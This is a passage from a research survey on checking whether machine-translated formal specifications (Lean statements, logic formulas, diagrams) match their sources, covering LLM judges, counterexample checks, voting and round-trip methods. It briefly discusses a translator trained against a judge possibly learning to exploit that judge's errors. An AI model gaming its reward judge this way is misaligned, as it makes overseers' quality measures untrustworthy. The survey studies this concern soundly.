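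Most of the defects in Beyond Compilation were in the English text, not the translation. One exercise claims that for any function f that is smooth in the complex sense near the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0, there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

Sampling found the counterexample f(z) = eᶻ. With m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so the claim requires |z| ≤ C|z|². C must then be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. The Lean version faithfully translated this false claim, and every other method accepted it.

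Numerical sampling tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful to its source. In a library of theorems, the author presumably intended a true statement, so flagging a false one is useful. Someone grading a translator might count the same flag as a false rejection, because a faithful translation of a false statement is also false.

Sampling also misses some unfaithful statements that are true. For example, if a translation restricted the formula for Γ to real numbers, the formula would still hold at every point sampled. The check cost more than GPT-5.5's direct judgement, at about $0.20 per statement compared with $0.04. It made 2.6 paid calls on average, presumably to a language model.

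The vacuity checks found few defects but caught one that everything else missed. The reference work lists the zeros of a certain function in order of their distance from the origin, while the Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros in order of their real parts. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part and such a list can have no first entry. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, but Lean accepted the proof and all the language-model judges approved the statement.

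When run without finished proofs, the vacuity checks in Beyond Compilation raised many false alarms. They flagged 11 statements that had been labelled correct, and only one was defective. A statement with an easy proof can still be what the author meant. The semantic checks caught all 20 statements that the researchers had deliberately given impossible assumptions, but the vacuity checks caught none of them.

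### Precise evidence that is rarely available

Che and colleagues built ProofPatch, a tool that helps people review Lean statements. It searches for counterexamples, tests whether the assumptions contradict each other, and removes each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem needs it. For example, n − m + m = n holds for natural numbers when m ≤ n. After removing the assumption m ≤ n, the tool tries n = 0 and m = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0. The theorem therefore needs the assumption.

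The researchers ran these checks on 1,527 statements labelled faithful or unfaithful, most of them model translations of textbook exercises:

| Evidence counted | Statements flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples and contradictory assumptions | 47 | 0.96 | about 5% |
| The same, plus unnecessary assumptions | 85 | 0.88 | about 8% |

Only two of the 47 flags in the first row disagreed with the labels, and the labels may be wrong in both cases. The two statements formalize the same exercise and are false when n = 0, a value the reference version excludes.

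Recall is low because most unfaithful statements were true and consistent but didn't match the intended meaning. For example, "every number has a larger one" and "some number is larger than every other" differ only in the order of two quantifiers. Lean can disprove the second, but if an author meant the second and a model wrote the first, these checks would find nothing wrong.

Coverage also depends on the tool and the data. Mei and Douglas's numerical check flagged 85 of the 204 ProofNet statements labelled incorrect, or 42%. People wrote the ProofNet statements, while models wrote most of ProofPatch's, so the difference in coverage does not show which tool is better.

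Che and colleagues also tested whether the evidence helps a language-model judge, Qwen3.5-122B. The judge was 84.5% accurate alone, 84.0% with the evidence in its prompt, and 84.7% when a counterexample or contradiction automatically overruled it. The judge had already rejected 40 of the 47 flagged statements, so overruling it changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. The evidence is still useful for individual statements, because a reviewer can check a counterexample without trusting the judge.

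ProofPatch can also detect when an earlier human verdict may no longer apply. If someone changes a definition that a theorem uses, the theorem's meaning can change even though its text stays the same. ProofPatch therefore compares statements and definitions in the form that Lean's proof checker uses. In a simulation of 12,898 approvals across 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to Mathlib files, it sent 118 approvals back for review. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of those.

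## Language models as judges in place of experts

Unlike a compiler or a prover, a language model can read both the description and the specification and judge whether they match. This lets researchers grade far more specifications than an expert panel could. Without a reference specification, though, the model can rely only on the description and its own understanding.

### From one grade to many

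The simplest judge gives a single verdict on the whole specification. Chen and colleagues tested seven models in this role on the 859 benchmark statements their experts had checked. The table gives precision and recall for the verdict "faithful".

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
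| CriticLean-14B, trained for this task | 79.1% | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| QwQ | 77.9% | 75.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.3% |

Even with the most accurate judge, about one accepted statement in six was unfaithful. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because a judge that accepted everything would have been right most of the time. The experts' error rates put that baseline at about 74%, while most of the judges' scores imply about 62%. (The two figures should match, so one calculation may omit some statements.)

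A judge can estimate a system's overall success rate to within a few points while being wrong about one statement in six, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3 grade the translations of their own model, ReForm-8B. Qwen3 judged 87.7% of them faithful on miniF2F and 65.6% on ProofNet, while human evaluation gave 86.1% and 69.4%.

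Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, introduced LeanScorer, which grades each condition and conclusion separately:

1. A language model splits the description into its conditions and conclusions.
2. A second call to a model compares each part with the Lean statement and rates it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency.
3. A formula turns the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, and statements need 0.6 to pass.

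A single major inconsistency gives a score of zero. Otherwise, the formula takes the share of parts that match perfectly and reduces it by 10% if there is one minor inconsistency, or by 20% per minor inconsistency if there are several. With four parts, one minor inconsistency gives 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.675, and two give 2/4 × 0.6 = 0.30. The final score combines such values with the ratings.

On problems from China's university entrance exam, with DeepSeek-V3 in every role, LeanScorer had a precision of 94% and a recall of 89%. A single verdict from the same model had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 73%, so checking part by part made the judge much stricter. Some translators wrote statements that listed all the right conditions but had `True` as their conclusion, and LeanScorer still occasionally passed them.

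Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Gold Standards*, score each criterion separately. Their judge answers nine questions about a formalization, such as whether its quantifiers, constants and operators match the source. The answers produce scores for logic, mathematical content and clarity. A prover adds a fourth score, for validity, and the grade is the average of the four.

To test the method, two people independently ranked three formalizations of each of 100 statements. A person had written one of the three, and models the other two. The table shows how often a judge ordered two formalizations the same way as each ranker.

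| | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one overall grade | 60% and 59% | 65% and 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, nine questions | 73% and 64% | 69% and 69% |
| GPT-5.4, one overall grade | 59% and 59% | 61% and 63% |
| GPT-5.4, nine questions | 69% and 60% | 75% and 71% |

With nine questions, the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But many of the comparisons were probably easy, because only 10–14% of the same two models' formalizations of ProofNet's test problems were valid Lean. The prover's score alone could therefore settle many comparisons with a human-written version.

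The nine answers are also not independent. On flawed formalizations, the models' scores for logic, content and clarity tended to rise and fall together, while a human expert's hardly did.

### Judges from different families

When two language models from different companies judge the same translations, one is often just stricter than the other. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, along with many that GPT-5.2 rejected. *FormalScience* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1-mini and a small Qwen model. On the outputs of the two strongest translators, over 95% of the judges' disagreements were cases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted and Qwen rejected. Requiring both judges to accept, in the hope that one catches errors the other misses, then gives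 almost the same verdicts as using the stricter one alone.

An expert confirmed as faithful 135 of 138 translations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini had both accepted. However, the expert could see the judges' scores. The expert also reviewed no rejected translations, so the audit could not measure how many faithful ones the judges had rejected.

### Three human audits in *Beyond Compilation*

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough follow-up test on 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. None had a reference version in Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

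The researchers compared these verdicts with human judgement in three audits. Two covered their own agent, which let GPT-5.2 search Lean's library and read compiler messages. The third covered Aristotle, a reasoning system from the company Harmonic.

| Outputs reviewed | Reviewers | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the agent's accepted outputs | One expert | 67 of 70 | |
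| All the agent's rejected outputs that compiled | Three, blinded | | 54 of 67 |
| Aristotle's outputs for 60 random statements, one missing | Three, blinded | 44 of 46 | 10 of 13 |

In the third audit, the automatic verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases, or 91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 96%. A rule that accepted every output that compiled would have done almost as well, matching in 53 cases. Six outputs did not compile, which automatically made them unfaithful, and people judged 47 of the other 53 faithful. The judges caught four of the six unfaithful outputs that compiled, but they also rejected three faithful ones.

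The judges made much more difference with the agent, which had learned from compiler messages how to produce valid Lean but often changed the meaning of the statements. Its Lean compiled for 198 of the 227 statements, and the judges accepted 131. The two audits of its outputs suggest that about 60 of the 198 were unfaithful and that the judges accepted only about six of those.

The reviewers often disagreed. On Aristotle's outputs, two reviewers gave the same verdict in 76–91% of cases, depending on the pair. When two agreed, the automatic verdict matched theirs 93–96% of the time, and the third reviewer's matched 80–98% of the time. Only 32 of the 44 accepted outputs that all three reviewers had scored would count as faithful if an output had to satisfy all three.

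One disagreement was about the claim that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version looks like a direct translation, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2, while Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

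Zhang and colleagues also ran LeanScorer on Aristotle's outputs. It agreed with the human majority in 45 of 59 cases, fewer than the compiler alone did, because it rejected 11 faithful outputs. LeanScorer used DeepSeek-V3, an older model than the other two judges used, so the comparison does not show that grading part by part is the weaker design.

### Why the mistakes lean towards rejection

In the audits of the agent, the judges wrongly rejected 13 outputs and wrongly accepted about six. One reason for the wrong rejections is the high threshold. Grades of 7 and 8, which are meant for translations that mostly match but have a noticeable difference, fail. A failing grade from either judge is also enough to reject a translation. For example, Gemini gave a 5 to a translation of "every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups", although GPT-5.2 gave it a 9 and every reviewer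 accepted it.

A judge might also reject unfamiliar Lean because it does not know the library's definitions. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade 74 rejected outputs again, three times with the relevant definitions in the prompt and three times without. The definitions did not help. In both conditions, GPT-5.2 accepted by majority vote the same 8 of the 16 outputs that people had judged faithful.

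The repeat grading itself was more useful. When GPT-5.2 graded the outputs again without the definitions, it accepted only 1 of the 58 unfaithful ones. Gemini alone had originally rejected four of the 16 faithful outputs, so GPT-5.2 probably reversed its verdict on roughly four of the other twelve. Grading rejected outputs again looks like an easy way to recover some faithful translations.

If a system keeps revising whatever its judge rejects, a false rejection can not only lower a score but also lead the system to spoil a correct draft. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) prove in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* that a system that stops revising as soon as a draft passes every check can spoil a correct first draft only if a check wrongly rejects it. In their tests on everyday inferences, a check rejected a correct first draft in 24% of the problems, and revision spoiled a correct draft in 8%.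 On ProofNet, a check rejected a correct first draft in 16% of the problems, but revision spoiled none of the drafts that people reviewed.

### When the judge is older than the translator

In October 2026, the *Beyond Compilation* researchers had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate the same 227 statements without tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own translations made without tools.

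GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, 25 from GPT-6 Astra and 29 from Claude Opus 5.5. A later review found translation errors in only 4 of them. It attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these causes.

This could have happened without GPT-5.2 getting worse at judging. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows the results when it grades 1,000 translations from a weak system and 1,000 from a strong one.

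| | 30% unfaithful | 1% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 79% | 8% |

The same judge is useful for finding the weak system's errors but nearly useless for finding the strong system's. Taking its rejections at face value would put the strong system's error rate at about 11% instead of 1%. The judge would still rank the two systems correctly if its own error rates were the same for both.

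In 20 of the 50 rejections that did not reflect translation errors, GPT-5.2 objected to a correct but unusual way of writing the statement in Lean. In 10, it accepted an essentially identical translation from the other model, and in 9 its stated reason was mathematically wrong.

The remaining 11 involved defective statements, which GPT-5.2 judged inconsistently. One textbook states that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, a condition that separates points from one another, but the condition should apply to Y. Both models copied the mistake in almost the same words. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 4 to GPT-6 Astra's version because of the mistake, but a 10 to Claude Opus 5.5's. For three other false statements, it rejected Claude Opus 5.5's corrections and accepted GPT-6 Astra's literal translations.

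### A review done by models

Language models also carried out the review that found only four translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each rejection with access to Lean and the textbooks. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked Claude's conclusions and decided the cases where only one of the two had found a translation error.

Zhang and colleagues validated this procedure on 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, from their own agent and Aristotle:

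- Of the 57 that people considered unfaithful, the review identified 47, so it missed about one error in six.
- Of the 12 that people considered faithful, it cleared eight. Lean showed that two of the other four really were wrong, so in those cases the review was right and the human majority was not.
- When two human reviewers agreed, the review matched them 84–91% of the time, compared with 77–84% for the third reviewer.

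If the review missed errors by the newer models at the same rate, the 54 rejections would include about five real errors instead of four. But the newer models' errors may be harder to find. Each reviewing model also belonged to the same family as one of the translators, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work. The review of the newer models differed slightly from the validated version, because the first reviewer could see the other model's translation of the same statement if GPT-5.2 had accepted it. This may have made the reviewer more likely to decide that the judge was wrong.

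Some of the evidence does not depend on the reviewers. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word but received grades of 10 and 2. This shows that GPT-5.2 graded inconsistently, although both statements in an equivalent pair could be unfaithful.

### Checking diagrams against requirements

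Judges can also check models of a system's behaviour. *MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking sequence diagrams, which show the messages that users and components send one another, in order. The tool compares a diagram with the written requirements and lists the problems it finds, so an engineer can check each one.

In a pilot on 16 diagrams, a model that compared the whole diagram with the whole text found only 10 of the 27 problems that experienced engineers had reported. MCeT adds two narrower checks. The first tests whether the requirements support each individual message in the diagram, and the second tests whether the diagram implements each individual requirement.

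In the pilot, 88% of the problems the second check reported were real, compared with 40% for the check on single messages. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a message makes sense only in context. For example, the tool reported that a message lacked a necessary condition, although the diagram already placed it in a block with that condition.

When its checks disagree, MCeT therefore uses the result of the more reliable one. In one example, the check on messages reports that Cat's reply to Bob should go in the opposite direction. The check on requirements finds no error in "Cat returns the data to Bob", so the tool drops the reported error.

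On the full set of industrial diagrams, 81% of the problems that MCeT reported were real, compared with 58% for the single comparison. MCeT found 65% of the problems that engineers had reported, up from about 34%. It also found an average of six problems per diagram that the engineers had not reported. It still missed about a third of the engineers' findings, so a diagram may be incorrect even if MCeT reports no problems.

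*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) tested judges on UML class diagrams, which show the kinds of objects in a system and how they relate, but not how the system behaves. In an exam, first-year students had drawn 92 diagrams of an electricity supplier's business. Six openly available models and three teaching assistants graded them on the same 40 criteria, awarding 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each.

The models gave the same mark as the assistants 85–89% of the time. Their accuracy varied with the type of criterion:

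| Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether a class is present | 97.5% |
| Relationships between classes | 84.7% |
| Multiplicities, such as "each port belongs to one station" | 82.7% |
| Chains of three or more connected classes | 81–82% |
| The "Maintenance Operator", introduced at the end of the exam text | 55–60% |

The study suggests that the models attended less to the end of the text. However, all the late criteria concerned the same class, which may have been harder to grade. Five of the six models also graded more harshly than the assistants. The harshest, Qwen3-80B, gave a lower mark than the assistants 5.6 times as often as a higher one.

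The models had an easier task than a judge working only from a description, because the criteria already listed the expected classes and relationships. The study describes their performance as close to a teaching assistant's, but the assistants divided the diagrams among themselves, so it did not measure how often two assistants would agree. Even so, the study sensibly recommends having models mark whether each class is present and having people check the multiplicities and longer chains.

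### What judges offer, and the errors they share with authors

The clearest argument for using language models as judges is their low cost. GPT-5.5's direct verdicts in Mei and Douglas's study cost about four cents per statement, far less than an expert's time. But a judge's verdicts can be inconsistent. When GPT-5.2 regraded 40 accepted translations from the newer models, it rejected four.

Several of these studies also found that model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is a weak standard when people often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of model judges of code summaries and other software texts, found that when human raters disagreed, combining their ratings into one label often made the judges seem to match or surpass people.

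A judge can also agree with human annotators on most translations and still miss most of the errors. For their final evaluation, Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge its own Lean translations. On ProofNet, it agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time but accepted 72.1% of the unfaithful translations. Both figures are possible because only about one translation in eight was unfaithful.

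A model that misunderstands a description while translating it may well misunderstand it again when judging the translation. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex passed about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. Using a different model as the judge does not necessarily help. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini check individual statements against their source sentences, and it missed 73.3% of the unfaithful ones on ProofNet.

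People can make the same mistake. One of Aristotle's translations concerned a convergent series but used a Lean notion of a sum that requires absolute convergence, a stronger condition. GPT-5.2, Gemini and two of the three human reviewers accepted it, and the researchers found the error only through a later check in Lean.

There is less evidence that judges favour their own output or that of models in the same family. In *Beyond Compilation*, people confirmed 95.7% of acceptances both for the agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, and for Aristotle, so GPT-5.2 does not seem to have judged its own output more leniently. *Beyond Gold Standards* also found no family bias, since a GPT judge and a Qwen judge both preferred GPT-4.1's translations to those of a small Qwen model. But GPT-4.1's translations were so much better that a slight bias would not have changed the ranking.

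A translator trained to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues used CriticLean to reward ReForm during training. CriticLean later judged 92.2% of ReForm-8B's miniF2F translations faithful, six points more than people did. But on ProofNet, CriticLean and people both judged 69.4% faithful, so the evidence that ReForm learned to exploit CriticLean is mixed.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct an average score for them, but rates measured on one dataset may not hold on another. The DeepSeek judge missed 72.1% of the unfaithful translations on ProofNet but only 2.1% on miniF2F.

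## Agreement between independent translations

Researchers can have a model translate the same description several times and accept a specification only if the translations agree. This check requires no tests, reference specification or human reviewer. It assumes that correct translations agree with one another more often than wrong ones do.

### Voting for the largest group

In *plurality voting*, a prover sorts the translations into groups of logically equivalent specifications, and the largest group is chosen. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used such groups to score GPT-4's translations of mathematical problems. One problem states that 0.666… times 6 is 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the recurring decimal as 0.66, 2/3, 2/3 and 0.6666. The two correct translations form one group and each wrong translation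 forms its own, so voting selects 2/3.

Voting fails when one wrong translation is more common than the correct one. Dai and colleagues give the example of `can_arrange`, a function that should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. For [6,0,1,2,3], it should return 1, counting from zero.

The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. The largest group, with 8 of them, amounts to:

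`result = -1 OR (result is a drop AND no drop comes later)`

Only 5 were correct. One way to write the correct version is:

`(result = -1 OR result is a drop) AND no drop comes later`

The two versions differ only in where the brackets are. The first accepts -1 for every list. The second accepts -1 only if no drop comes after position -1. Any drop comes after that position, so the second version accepts -1 only for lists without a drop. For [6,0,1,2,3], the first version accepts both 1 and -1, and the second accepts only 1.

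Voting therefore picks the version that is too weak, by 8 to 5. Drawing more samples would probably make this worse, because the model seems to write the wrong version about 27% of the time and the correct one about 17%. Dai and colleagues show a faulty program that stops its search one position too early and returns -1 for this list, and the winning specification accepts that answer.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested voting on 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. An expert reviewed the other 20, using real deployments to confirm what each rule should allow. For 8 of these, voting chose a specification that matched the expert's reference. For 7 it chose one that was too strict, and for 5 one that was too weak. The review did not cover the 44 unanimous rules, so it cannot show how often every translation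 was wrong in the same way.

### Why samples repeat the same mistakes

Errors are *correlated* if two translations make the same mistake more often than chance would predict. The best evidence on this comes from programs and multiple-choice tests rather than specifications. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. The effect was stronger for more accurate models, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

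In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-defence program from the same description, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

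Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trio failed on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but not mistakes they shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the possible benefit this removes. Across 224 programming problems, voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. This case is closest to plurality voting on specifications, where the samples usually come from one model.

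### Translating to prose and back

*Round-trip verification* checks each specification separately. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe it as follows:

1. A model translates the description into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into prose, without seeing the original description.
3. In another call, it translates this prose into a second formula.
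4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, the model tried to identify and redo the faulty step, up to three times, which raised the pass rates to 79–86%.

One of the researchers then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 1 had a minor error, as did 3 of the 11 that failed. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The other 8 formulas that failed were faithful, so a failed round trip is weak evidence of a bad specification.

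A pass is also less informative than it looks, because the back-translation starts from the formula and not from the original description. Suppose a model has written the wrong formula for `can_arrange`. An accurate back-translation would say that the result is either -1 or the last drop, and an accurate translation of that sentence would reproduce the wrong formula. The better a model is at the second and third steps, the more reliably its mistakes in the first step pass the check. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check passes if both the first translation and the second formula omit the same condition. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, likewise warn that a successful round trip does not always mean the forward translation was right. Their own check instead compares the back-translation with the original text,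 clause by clause.

### One intent in two notations

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write the specification in two notations with different structures, which they call *contrapuntal languages*. They build a new pair of notations for each task:

1. The model writes ten sample specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts each sample into pieces, in two different ways. The pieces from one set of cuts form the first notation, and the pieces from the other form the second.
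3. The model writes ten new specifications in each notation.
4. A program expands them all back into ordinary logic, and a solver looks for a specification in one notation that is equivalent to one in the other. The method accepts only specifications with such a match.

The wrong formula for `can_arrange` shows how the cutting works. Each □ below is a gap for another piece:

| Piece | Meaning | In first notation | In second notation |
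|---|---|---|---|
| `NONE_OR(□)` | The result is -1, or □ | Yes | Yes |
| `DROP_AND(□)` | The result is a drop, and □ | Yes | No |
| `BOTH(□, □)` | □ and □ | No | Yes |
| `DROP` | The result is a drop | No | Yes |
| `LAST` | No drop comes later | Yes | Yes |

In the first notation, the wrong formula is `NONE_OR(DROP_AND(LAST))`, a chain of three pieces. In the second, it is `NONE_OR(BOTH(DROP, LAST))`, which has four pieces and a branch. The model therefore can't write the formula in one notation and get the other version by swapping names. When the program builds the real notations, a solver chooses the cuts so that this holds for every sample.

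The second notation can also express the correct specification, as `BOTH(NONE_OR(DROP), LAST)`. The first cannot, because every formula in it either always accepts -1, never accepts it, or is just `LAST`, which allows results that are not drops. This is why both notations use pieces from all ten samples. Both can then express any sample that is correct, but if none is, the pieces may not be enough to build a correct specification.

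The solver has to prove that the two specifications are equivalent because their texts look different by design, and comparing them on a few correct examples could miss a difference in meaning. For example, both versions of the `can_arrange` specification accept every correct answer, and they differ only when the proposed answer is -1 for a list that contains a drop. A proof covers every possible list and result. If the solver runs out of time, the pair does not count as a match.

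Dai and colleagues tested whether the two notations really make shared mistakes rarer. They took pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often the two were equivalent:

| | Both in ordinary logic | One in each notation |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% |

The rate fell by almost half on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, but only slightly on the easier HumanEval+. The notations reduce the correlation without removing it. In another test, the researchers built each notation from a different half of the samples and dropped the requirement for different structures, and the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms. This may be partly because the two notations could no longer express all the same samples.

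### Fewer verdicts, more of them right

The main comparison covers 161 HumanEval+ tasks and 175 LiveCodeBench tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash in two modes. Each method could use 30 model responses per task. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every correct output tested and caught every mutant, here a faulty version of the program. The table averages the results for the three model settings:

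| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Mutants caught: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 49.3% | 28.2% | 88.9% | 68.5% | 64.6% | 52.0% |
| Plurality voting | 52.4% | 42.7% | 92.8% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Two notations | 60.3% | 56.6% | 98.6% | 96.2% | 29.8% | 8.8% |

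The mutant columns include only specifications that had accepted all the correct outputs.

Dai and colleagues report that their method raises the share of correct specifications by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. These are relative gains over the best alternative for each model setting, or about 5 and 14 percentage points. With Qwen in thinking mode on HumanEval+, the round trip did slightly better than the two notations (70.6% compared with 68.8%).

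Tasks with many accepted specifications have more influence on these percentages. When every task counts equally, the two notations score 51% on HumanEval+ and 47% on LiveCodeBench, while voting scores 33% and 20%. The two notations have a larger advantage by this measure, but for a typical task, a specification accepted by the best method is still about as likely to be wrong as right. Some specifications counted as wrong may be faithful, because an output that the solver could not decide counted against the specification. The LiveCodeBench figures come from only about 15 tasks per model setting.

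The remaining errors often make the specification too strict. On LiveCodeBench, every Qwen specification that accepted all the correct outputs also caught every mutant, so all the accepted specifications counted as wrong there had rejected a correct output or left one undecided. Such a specification can cause a verifier to reject a good program, which wastes time but is usually less dangerous than approving a bad one.

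The method gives no verdict on 70% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The model's initial samples included at least one correct specification for 39.17% and 12.97% of tasks, respectively. Voting can only choose among these samples, but it accepted a specification for 73.3% of the HumanEval+ tasks, so it must have been wrong on at least about a third of them. Dai and colleagues treat the 39.17% and 12.97% as upper limits for any method, and cite as a strength that their method's coverage comes closest to them. But a method that can build a correct specification from pieces of wrong ones could exceed these limits, and coverage alone does not show that a method accepted the right specifications.

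Multiplying coverage by the share correct per task gives a rough idea of what happens to 100 tasks:

| | Correct specification | Wrong or undecided specification | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, two notations | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| HumanEval+, voting | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| LiveCodeBench, two notations | 4 | 5 | 91 |
| LiveCodeBench, voting | 10 | 39 | 51 |

Voting produces more correct specifications in total, but also many more wrong ones. Comparing translations in two notations suits someone who can send the unresolved tasks to a person and wants few wrong specifications among the rest.

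The method used about 50,000 to 66,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per HumanEval+ task and 83,000 to 99,000 per LiveCodeBench task. On average, it used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round trip.

Dai and colleagues also examined 216 failures of their method. In 39% of them, it had accepted a wrong specification, usually for a task where none of the initial samples was correct. In the other 61%, it accepted nothing. Some of these failures occurred because the model wrote invalid specifications or the solver ran out of time, so stronger models and solvers should increase coverage.

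Stronger solvers would not help with a misreading that every translation shares, like the one all six models made of the Ansible request. A model can express the same misreading in either notation, and the solver will correctly prove that the two specifications match.

### When disagreement means the description is unclear

Disagreement can be useful even when it prevents a verdict. Dai and colleagues noticed this with the exercise about rotated words, whose description does not cover the empty word. In ordinary logic, 13 of 22 valid specifications gave yes for the empty word and matched the benchmark, while only 2 followed the main alternative, which gave no. Voting would have settled on yes without revealing any doubt. Comparing the two notations exposed the doubt, because 8 of 10 specifications in one gave no and all 10 in the other gave yes.

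Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use disagreement between translations to test for ambiguity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines five times, and flagged the 12 requirements for which at least two translations were not equivalent. In their example, a requirement gives a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C. One translation excludes both endpoints, another includes both, and a third excludes 33°C but includes 40°C. A solver identifies 33°C and 40°C as the values on which the translations differ.

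The system then had the model rewrite each flagged requirement until all five translations agreed, which worked for all 12. A person reviews the new wording only afterwards, which is risky because the model has already chosen one of the readings. Agreement on the new text shows that the wording is clearer, but not that it means what the author intended. A reviewer who sees only "33°C to 40°C inclusive" may not realize that the original could be read another way.

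*ClarifySTL*, by Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), asks the user about ambiguities before settling on a formula. It writes several candidate formulas in signal temporal logic, translates them back into prose and looks for the point on which they differ. One requirement is that if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, another signal x₂ will decrease "for the next 30 seconds". The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. In a human evaluation, 94.3% of its questions about ambiguity were effective.

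A clear answer doesn't guarantee a correct translation, however. The user in this example had also specified that x₂ should decrease by 0.5, and the paper gives the final formula as:

`F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)`

This requires x₂ to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the whole run, whenever x₁ exceeds 0.2. The user instead wanted x₂ to decrease by 0.5, with the 30 seconds starting at the moment they chose.

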